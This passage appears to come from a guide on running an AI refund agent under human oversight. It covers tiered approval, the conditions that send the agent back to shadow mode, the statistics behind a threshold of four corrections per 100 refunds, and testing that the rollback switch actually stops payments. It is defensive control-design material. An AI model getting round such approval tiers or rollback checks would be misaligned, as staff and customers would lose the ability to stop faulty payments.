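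Staff still decide everything else, and the agent stays in shadow mode on those requests. Full autonomy may never be worthwhile for some of them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those a person must approve. A refund to a different card could always require approval, however good the agent's record becomes.

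Before the canary release, the shop should also decide what will send the agent back to shadow mode:

- One payment to the wrong person, one double payment or one broken limit.
- Four or more refunds that staff have to correct among the last 100.
- A new model, prompt, tool or data source that the shop hasn't tested.
- A failure of the courier's tracking feed, or a sharp rise in requests of an unfamiliar type.

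The threshold of four corrections balances early detection against false alarms. If staff normally have to correct 1% of the agent's refunds, a block of 100 will reach four by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate rises to 5%, a block of 100 will reach four about 74% of the time. A threshold of two would detect the change sooner, but it would cause false alarms in about a quarter of blocks at the normal 1% rate.

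The switch back to shadow mode needs its own test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports that when the developer prepared to make the monitor's alarms count, he found that the program never loaded the required setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode. It would be worse if the refund shop's agent failed to return to shadow mode, because it would keep paying customers after everyone believed it had stopped. An engineer can switch the agent back, attempt a one-cent refund and check that no money arrives. AWS recommends testing rollback every quarter, but a shop that handles money should also test it before the first canary payment.

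Returning to shadow mode stops new payments but doesn't undo old ones, so staff have to look for earlier refunds with the same fault and honour any promises the agent has made to customers. They also have to take over its work. At two minutes each, 400 requests take about 13 hours a day, so a shop that has moved its clerks to other jobs may hesitate to switch the agent off.
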